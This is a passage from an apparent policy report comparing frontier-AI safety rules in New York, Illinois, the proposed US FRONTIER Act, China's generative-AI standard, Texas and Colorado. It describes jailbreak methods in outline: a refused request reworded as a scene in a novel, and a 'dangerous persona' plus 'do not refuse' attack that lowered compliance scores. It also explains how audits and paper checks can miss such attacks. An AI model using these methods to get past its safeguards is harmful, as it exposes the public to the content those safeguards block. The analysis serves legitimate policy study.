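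The first text was also more specific about testing than SB 53. The developer had to describe in detail how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and whether someone could misuse it, modify it or combine it with other software in a way that increased the risk. It had to record the tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, so a note that red-teamers had spent 200 hours on the model would not have been enough. It had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. But the Act did not require outside testers, a minimum number of attempts or a maximum rate of successful attacks.

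One clause dealt with harm that a person causes by using a model, which would include most harm from jailbreaks. Such harm would have counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Developers can foresee that people will try to jailbreak their models, though they could dispute that a mass killing is a *probable* result. The last condition would have separated attacks with known defences from attacks that nobody yet knew how to stop. The weaknesses FAR.AI found were all to known classes of attack for which defences existed, and a developer with similar weaknesses would have had difficulty arguing that it could not have prevented the harm.

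Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed amendments with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. Her objection was reasonable, since the Act did not define an unreasonable risk, yet developers would have had to judge it before release. The amendments removed this standard instead of making it more specific.

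| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Trained a frontier model, or started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Release of a model posing an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Safeguards | Must be "appropriate" | Must follow the developer's own framework |
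| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What New York requires from 2027

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, follows California's model. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for adopting one that is too weak.

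New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York therefore has a better argument against a framework that promises only "appropriate testing", although a detailed description of a poor test would still comply.

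New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. However, it now uses California's narrow definition of an incident, so developers do not have to report a jailbreak that hurts nobody. The first version of New York's law covered the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could have met that test before anyone was injured.

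New York also created a specialised regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will receive the incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid their share of its costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The statement covers a company's identity, owners and contacts, and the Act does not give the office express power to reject a company because its models are unsafe.

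The office can write rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring more reporting or publication. It could plausibly use this power to restore some of the testing detail that the legislature removed, for example by requiring developers to report how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded. A rule capping the attack success rate would be much harder to defend in court, because the Act does not require any level of robustness and the legislature has just repealed the provision that came closest to requiring one.

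### Illinois's yearly audit

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit begin a year later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

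The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice, and the Act does not remove the auditor's incentive to be rehired the next year.

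The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe how it conducted the audit.

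The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Either office can request access to the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. The Act therefore gives a private auditor a clearer right than the state to see unredacted material.

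### Does the auditor have to attack the model?

The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on frameworks, which mainly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. The Act does not require the auditor to attack the model. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), developers will have to show that their processes "are actually operating as intended". This is better than relying on a developer's own account, but a process can operate as intended and still produce a model that is easy to break.

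Suppose a developer promises to have an outside firm attack each new model for four weeks and to repair every serious weakness. If its auditor reads the firm's report and finds that the firm stopped after three weeks, or that a manager reclassified a serious weakness as minor shortly before launch, the auditor must report any material failure, and the public may learn of it. But if a developer promises "appropriate testing" and runs 20 automated prompts, its auditor could report substantial compliance even if a stranger could easily find a universal jailbreak.

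The audit duty could be read more broadly, because the section that the auditor checks also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. If a developer states that its filters block 99% of requests for help with nerve agents, an auditor could reasonably want to test the filters before certifying that the developer complied. The developer could reply that the Act gives auditors access to "materials", not to models, and that the test logs are enough. The developer's argument is probably stronger as long as the logs are complete. If they are missing or contradictory, the auditor has a stronger case for running its own test, and should at least mention the problem in its report.

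The annual audit report may also describe safeguards on a model that the developer has already replaced, because leading developers release several models a year. It will still show whether the company keeps its promises, which a buyer or regulator would want to know before trusting its next framework.

A developer that does not commission an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. An unfavorable audit carries no separate penalty, but violating the framework does, and the auditor's findings could serve as evidence. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The Act contains no liability shield and preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

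If a federal law requires equivalent incident reporting and audits, the Illinois state agency can designate it, and a developer that meets the federal requirements will then count as complying with the Illinois Act. New York's law has a similar provision, but only for incident reports. Both laws let the state decide whether the federal rules are adequate. The proposals in Congress would take that decision away from the states.

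### The June draft and the July bill

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before introducing a bill (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override was in section 121, which would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*).

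According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), one of the main reasons the sponsors gave for the draft was that a single national standard would be better than different rules in each state. This argument is weaker for frontier safety than for other areas of AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing a core template, so a company that complies with the strictest version of each rule would do little extra work for the others. Future state laws may differ more, especially if California adopts the baseline standards its officials recommended in November.

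According to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the draft also included the independent audits from the Illinois bill, which had just passed the state legislature, and would have greatly expanded them.

In July, the same six sponsors, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill limited to frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it entered the House on 23 July and went to two committees the same day. The bill's full text is public, but in early September LegiScan listed no further action and neither chamber had voted on it.

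### Would the FRONTIER Act judge the safeguards themselves?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. Developers would still write their own frameworks but would no longer decide the minimum contents alone.

The bill would count a company as a large frontier developer only if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with too few customers to meet the states' revenue threshold. Each large developer would need a yearly audit similar to Illinois's, but the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor would have access to the developer's staff and systems as well as its documents, which would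 make it easier to check a claim about a filter.

A stricter duty would apply to "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether it was sufficient. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show which benchmarks and methods it would use and how it would keep them up to date. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its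 advice.

Safeguards would be adequate if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose an assessor values a model's benefits at $20 billion and estimates a 0.1% chance that a jailbreak will lead to a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3%, the expected harm is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, and an optimistic forecast of the benefits could affect the result more than months of red-teaming.

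The test also compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so it would allow more risk from a more useful model. The comparison leaves out whether a further safeguard would be worth its cost. In the example with a 0.1% chance, a $10 million filter might halve the risk and so avoid $500 million in expected harm, but the model would pass without it. A court applying negligence law would be more likely to ask why the developer had left the filter out.

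The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to hire an assessor, give it access or respond to its reports. Failing an assessment would not automatically break the law, and regulations would specify when developers must make corrections. The assessor would be immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, but the bill does not give developers the same immunity.

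The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes cyber weapons, which fills a gap in the state laws on hacking by people. It could cover a criminal who uses a jailbroken chatbot to shut down a state's hospitals. The chatbot's help must not already be publicly available, which would exclude attack code that anyone could download.

### A federal power to stop a model

Under section 8 of the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the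 Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

The bill's procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards. If officials had acted because they feared an imminent catastrophe, the bill would have required them to use its procedure, which includes a time limit and a hearing. But the bypass was narrow, so it is weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe as the bill defines it. Officials might still have been able to use export controls on a different ground, such as ordinary national security.

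### What the override would leave to the states

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. Disclosure expressly includes the methods and results of red-teaming. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. Unlike the override in the June draft, this one has no expiry date.

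A state could argue that the word "new" protects obligations that existed before the federal law. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, and a court would probably read "new" to mean obligations beyond those in general law. But courts give a statute's text more weight than a sponsor's summary.

The clause also only partly matches the state laws. A duty to publish a framework is clearly about disclosure, but California could argue that the duty to *follow* the framework is not. A state ban on releasing dangerously unsafe models, like the one New York repealed, falls outside all three areas. A state minimum for how well safeguards must resist attack might also fall outside them, unless a court found that it conflicted with the federal scheme. Congress could therefore displace the existing, mild state laws while leaving room for stricter ones. The June draft's broader wording would have been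 more likely to block both, at least for three years.

The bill's override of state law has no separate start date, so it would seemingly apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework and commission their first audit, and verification of the largest companies would begin even later. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce developers' existing frameworks. The bill is meant to strengthen the law but could temporarily weaken it, although some federal duties, including publishing a report with each new model, would begin sooner.

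States would keep their generally applicable laws, including ordinary negligence law, and could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from it. The override is also limited to catastrophic risk, so a state could still legislate about many smaller harms from jailbreaks, such as a chatbot producing sexual images of a classmate.

### The Senate talks and the White House accord

The Senate negotiations are harder to describe exactly because public accounts of them come from aides and lobbyists. On 11 September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that senators were discussing a law that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a role in enforcing it. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described another proposal,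 under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also create a power to block releases and would override state AI laws.

Such a duty of care would resemble the one in the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and developers would have to produce evidence about the safeguards themselves. Limiting the duty to *known* major risks, as Rozen's report suggests, would make it hard to say how the duty applies to jailbreaks. Every developer knows that people will try to bypass its safeguards, but it may not know which technique will succeed. If the law covered only known techniques, developers would have a reason not to search hard for new ones.

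In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) soon reported disputes over how far the legislation should go, but still considered it the most likely route to a federal law in 2026. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

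Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, on the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks. The House draft would rely on claims for damages, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies on audits, licensed assessors and officials.

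On the day that news of the Senate deadlock appeared, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before them and a year before Illinois's audit duty begins.

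The accord is not a statute and does not override state law. A company that misses the December deadline will have broken a promise to the White House, but not a legal duty to hire an auditor. But if it falsely claimed to have hired one, California could argue that it had violated SB 53, which prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

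## China's numerical pass rates for generative AI services

China's technical standard for public generative AI services sets numerical pass rates, whereas EU and US law leave developers to judge how well their safeguards must work. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model should also refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The provider may write the test questions itself, and none of them has to be an attack.

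### The law requires an assessment and a standard supplies the numbers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt. Article 4 prohibits content such as incitement to subversion, promotion of terrorism, obscenity and false information, and requires effective measures against discrimination. Under Article 17, a provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A chatbot that anyone can ask about the news would easily qualify.

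Providers apply through the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If an app only calls a model that has already completed a filing, the local office registers the app instead. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filings and 955 apps had registered, according to the regulator's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which gives no test scores. The number of filed services had almost doubled in eleven months, from 663 on 1 December 2025 (Cui, Fang and colleagues, *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, 2026). Apps must show users which filed model they run on. In November, Apple began collecting compliance declarations from developers of generative AI apps for mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

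The percentages come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, rather than from the Interim Measures, which contain none. Providers were to assess themselves against TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003, and submit the report when they filed. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is published in English translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, whose own services such a standard covers, helped draft it.

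The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so a provider does not break the law simply by scoring 89%. But the law requires the assessment and the filing, and according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation. A provider that ignores the standard therefore has to persuade the regulator in some other way. The 2024 document explicitly allowed a provider to report that it did not conform to a provision, and then either prove that another measure was equally effective or set out a plan for meeting the requirement later. If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report.

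Under the standard's main text, providers "shall" ensure the 90% pass rate. The two refusal limits and the question bank sizes, which were in the main text of the 2024 document, are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text still requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but it no longer gives numbers, so the refusal limits have become less binding, at least on paper.

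### The three tests

The State Administration for Market Regulation standard lists 31 risks, and an answer is acceptable if it contains none of them. Its reference appendix describes three tests:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable in each check |
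| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

On a sample of 300, a model can therefore answer up to 15 forbidden questions and refuse up to 15 harmless ones and still pass. The provider should update the first two banks at least once a month.

The third test is the best idea in the standard because a model that refused everything would fail it. Such a model would be useless but do very well on the other two tests. The harmless questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a provider cannot pass simply by blocking politics. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the US state laws set a limit on needless refusals.

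A model can also avoid giving a harmful answer without refusing the question, by responding with a warning or a neutral explanation. In *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), a separate Chinese test, the best model refused only 69.98% of risky questions, far below 95%, yet only 0.36% of its responses counted as harmful. The models tested are old, but the gap between the two figures shows why the standard needs to measure both refusals and harmful answers.

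### The same questions, reworded

Suppose a model refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden questions in its provider's sample, or 97%, and passes. One question asks how to start a rumour that would cause panic in a city. The model refuses this, but writes the same plan when an attacker asks for it as a scene in a novel. If similar rewording works on 60 of the 291 refused questions, the refusal rate falls to 77%, although the same model would still pass the official test.

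Cui and colleagues measured this effect with 2,303 questions, most of them from a published test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the standard. On the original questions, 92.8% of answers were acceptable on average. The rate fell to 87.1% when the researchers added an instruction to adopt a dangerous persona, and to 76.0%, well below the pass mark, when they also told the model not to refuse.

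The Chinese models' average share of acceptable answers fell from 97.0% to 90.6%, while the other models' fell from 88.6% to 61.4%. An average Chinese model would still have passed, but only just, and its share of unacceptable answers had tripled from 3.0% to 9.4%. The persona alone made the Chinese models slightly safer, apparently because it triggered their safeguards. This crude attack put the same text before every question, and an attacker who adapted the wording to each refusal would probably do better.

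### What the percentage measures

The pass rate is the share of acceptable answers to one set of questions, when each question is asked once and the answers are judged by one set of people or programs. It does not measure how likely a determined user is to get something harmful.

Because providers can write their own question banks, two companies that both report 94% may have used tests of very different difficulty. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It does not require providers to keep those questions out of the bank that produces the official score, so a model may pass because it has learned those particular questions.

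A model can pass the refusal test while failing completely on one subject. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 17 risks it covers. If a model answered all 20 questions on terrorism and refused the other 480, it would refuse 96% of the bank and pass. A minimum refusal rate for each risk would prevent this, but the standard sets only a minimum number of questions for each.

The score also depends on who marks the answers. Three legal experts independently labelled 249 answers for Cui and colleagues, and the experts' agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An AI judge working alone, before it had learned from expert feedback, caught only 59% of the answers that most of the experts considered violations. If 15% of a model's answers were unacceptable and a checker caught only 59% of them, the provider would measure about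 9% and report a pass. The standard reduces this risk by also requiring people to check 1,000 answers, but those people may work for the provider.

The 90% mark is strict in one respect, because it applies to what the model itself produces, before any other processing. A provider should therefore not be able to get a weak model through by filtering its output. The EU's Article 15 instead applies to the whole system. The Chinese approach tests the training more directly but gives less information about the product people use. For example, none of the three tests measures how often an assistant built on a filed model would obey instructions hidden in emails.

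### Attack defences checked on paper

The standard requires providers to continuously monitor model inputs to prevent "malicious input attacks, such as injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks". They must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that poisoned training data can leave. Like the 90% pass rate, these requirements are mandatory clauses in the main text.

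Under the reference appendix, the assessor checks protections against input attacks and backdoors by reading documents. For input attacks, the assessor looks for a monitoring system, a plan for detecting attacks, and logs, and for backdoors, technical plans and inspection records. The assessor does not have to attack the model, and there is no maximum rate of successful attacks, so a provider with excellent paperwork could still have a detector that misses most jailbreaks.

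The standard allows providers to add attacks to their question banks, and a careful provider would do so. It defines risky questions as those that can cause the model to produce risky outputs, and these could include jailbreaks. It also requires providers to suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material, which makes it harder to keep trying new wordings. The 2024 document set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider choose and publish its own limit, which is more flexible but possibly weaker.

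In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei of the Chinese internet regulator's data and technology centre said that routine professional testing of safety guardrails, and for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, was still lacking and urgently needed, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). He was speaking about TC260's newly published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an approach in which tests change as the technology does, and outside checks and spot checks by regulators supplement companies' own assessments.

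The framework is guidance and does not change the pass rates. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said it was not mandatory but that regulators could use it as a yardstick. GB/T 45654 gained influence in much the same way, so the framework's advice on testing could matter before it becomes law. A draft standard on grading the security risks of AI applications followed a similar path in July, when the authorities released it for companies to study, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026).

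### Could other countries use the method?

Most of the test concerns political and social content. Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The main bank must have at least 50 questions for each of these 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, such as breach of privacy or copyright. The 17 therefore account for 850 of the minimum 1,130 questions, or 75%. They are also the only risks that the bank of forbidden questions has to cover.

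The 31 risks do not specifically include help with making weapons or breaking into computers. A request for a nerve agent could fall under terrorism or danger to health, but a provider could fill those categories with other questions. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to models that might write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy themselves. It set no test for these, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

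So a Chinese score provides little information about the risks that the EU's Code and the US state laws treat as most serious. It also does not clearly separate Chinese models from foreign ones, since five of the 11 non-Chinese models that Cui and colleagues tested met the compliance threshold. The differences were largest on constitutional and ideological questions.

Another country could adopt China's testing procedure but replace its risk categories, which include forbidden opinions. It could still require a minimum number of questions on each risk, regular updates, human checks and a limit on needless refusals. A democracy would have good reason to limit the categories to narrow subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, because a government that writes the questions a chatbot must refuse also decides what people can read.

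It would also need different numbers. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for tactless remarks about someone's age but would be absurd for working instructions for a chemical weapon, so no single figure could suit both. The standard gives no reason for its figures of 90% and 95%. The tests should involve real attacks, ideally from a secret bank that an outside body holds and changes often. Gray Swan's figures for chemical weapons suggest that such a test could distinguish between leading models, since GPT-6.2 Astra would pass a 5% limit on successful attempts and Gemini 4 Neon would narrowly fail. However, the limit would have to cover a realistic number of attempts, not just one.

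### After a provider passes

The standard accepts up to 10% unacceptable answers in a test sample, but passing does not exempt a provider from the Chinese central government's Interim Measures, which contain no such allowance for prohibited content. Article 9 of the Measures makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop the output, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities.

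In China, unlike in California, a jailbreak that produces such content can therefore be reportable even if nobody is hurt. If other laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Interim Measures contain no compliance defence, so a provider that scored 99% before release can use the score as evidence of care but is not guaranteed protection.

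## Texas's defence for developers who test, and proposals for wider protection

A Chinese provider that passes every official test can still face penalties if its service later produces illegal content. By contrast, under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a court cannot hold a developer liable to the state for a violation the developer discovered through red-teaming. But the Act does not require anyone to test, and it does not clearly require developers to fix what their tests find. Lawmakers in Illinois and California proposed going further and protecting developers from lawsuits by injured people.

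### The Texas Act prohibits bad intentions, not weak safeguards

The Act applies to anyone who does business in Texas, offers a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system there, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*. It therefore covers small companies as well as the large developers that California regulates.

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), chapter 552 of the Business and Commerce Code, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also bans developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, though showing that the system affects one group worse than another is not enough to prove that intent. Other bans cover systems intended solely to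 infringe constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, and chatbots intentionally made to describe sexual conduct while imitating a child. Government bodies face further limits, for example on scoring citizens by their social behaviour.

The Act does not cover most jailbreaks because it requires intent. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, the developer did not intend that result and may have spent millions trying to prevent it. A developer that released the same chatbot without safeguards would probably not violate the Act either, since carelessness does not meet the intent requirement. "Sole intent" is even harder to prove against the maker of a general image generator, because people also use it for harmless purposes.

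Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, although state agencies can also sanction people they license once a court has found a violation. If someone complains through the attorney general's website, the office can demand information about a system's known limitations and safeguards, which could include a red team's findings. Before suing, the attorney general must send a written notice and wait 60 days. If the company corrects the violation in that time, documents how it did so and makes any necessary changes to its internal policies, the attorney general cannot sue.

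A company that fails to cure a curable violation faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000. An incurable violation costs $80,000 to $200,000, and a continuing one costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so a developer that finds and fixes a problem before release does not need a defence against them.

### What section 552.105 protects

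Under section 552.105(e)(2), a court may not find a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through any of these routes:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing"
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework

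The framework the Act names is the generative AI profile of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Complying with it allows a company to rely on its internal review but is not a defence in itself. A company that never discovers the violation gets no protection from this clause, even if it follows the profile faithfully. No framework is required if the company discovers the violation through red-teaming.

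Section 552.105(e)(1) matters more for jailbreaks. It protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a way the Act prohibits. If someone jailbreaks an image generator to make an illegal deepfake, the developer has this defence whether or not it tested the model. The section also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", unless the state shows otherwise. It is unclear what this presumption adds, because no other provision in the chapter requires reasonable care.

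The testing defence is hard to reconcile with the intent requirement, because red-teaming shows what a chatbot does, while most violations depend on what its makers intended. Unintended behaviour is usually not a violation, and somebody at the company would already know about behaviour it intended. The defence is most useful in a large company where one team does not know what another has built. It could also help with the few rules that do not depend on intent, such as the state's existing biometric privacy law, which the Act incorporates.

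### A red team finds a violent character

Suppose a company runs an app in which people talk to fictional characters. To make one villain more convincing, a product manager instructs the model to urge users to take violent revenge on anyone who has wronged them. After launch, the company's red team finds that the character encourages testers to beat up a former friend. The instruction probably counts as intentionally encouraging people to harm others, even though the manager wanted to entertain users.

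If the company deletes the instruction that week, retests the character and changes how it approves new ones, it should be safe from a state lawsuit. The attorney general would have to send a notice before suing, and the company could answer with proof that it had already cured the violation, so it would not need the testing defence.

Suppose the character is popular, so the company files away the red team's report and changes nothing. The attorney general sends a notice, waits 60 days and sues. If the violation has lasted 100 days, the daily penalties alone come to between $200,000 and $4 million. Read literally, the defence still succeeds, because the company discovered the violation through red-teaming and the defence does not also require it to fix the violation. The company could apparently even leave the character online, because the defence covers every action under section 552.105,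 including one for an injunction.

A serious argument supports the literal reading. The attorney general can sue only if the violation remains uncured after the cure period, so most defendants will be companies that did not fix the problem in time. If the defence also required a fix, it would help only in unusual cases, such as a late repair, missing paperwork or a violation that nobody can undo.

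The literal reading also has absurd consequences. Feedback from any "other person who believes a violation has occurred" counts as a way to discover a violation, and that phrase arguably describes the attorney general's own notice. Almost any company could then claim that it discovered its violation when the state pointed it out. A court could avoid this by holding that the defence covers the violation only up to its discovery, and that a company that continues afterwards knowingly commits a new one. This seems the better reading, but the Act's wording makes it difficult to adopt. The Act defines neither "develop" nor "deploy", as Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* points out, so it is unclear whether keeping a chatbot online counts as deploying it again each day.

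The Act also does not specify how thorough the testing must be, who must do it or when. A company might qualify for the testing defence after one afternoon of automated prompts that happened to reveal the violation, but would not qualify after months of testing that missed it. A court would also have to decide whether a company "discovers" something through testing if its own product manager wrote it.

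### Injured people can still sue

Texas's defence is available to "a defendant in an action under this section", and only the attorney general can bring such an action. If a user of a developer's AI system injures someone, the injured person can still sue the developer for negligence. The developer's red-team report might even help that person's case, because it shows that the developer knew about the danger.

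The company could point to section 552.101(b), under which the chapter provides no basis for a private right of action for a violation of the chapter "or any other law". The natural meaning is that the Act creates no new right to sue, not that it abolishes existing ones. The legislature used much clearer words in a 2025 law on data breaches, *S.B. No. 2610*, whose title describes "a limitation on civil liability of business entities". The AI Act contains no comparable language.

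### Colorado required a fix, then repealed the defence

Colorado wrote a similar defence a year before Texas. Its AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. A company could defend itself against the attorney general if it "discovers and cures" a violation as a result of red-teaming, internal review or feedback it had encouraged, whereas Texas does not require the company to cure the violation.

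The company also had to comply with a recognised risk framework, regardless of how it had found the violation. The Act accepted NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), and equivalent frameworks at least as strict as the Act itself. The company had to prove that it met all these conditions. Under such a rule, the owner of the violent character would lose its defence if it left the character online. As in Texas, the defence did not apply to private claims under other laws.

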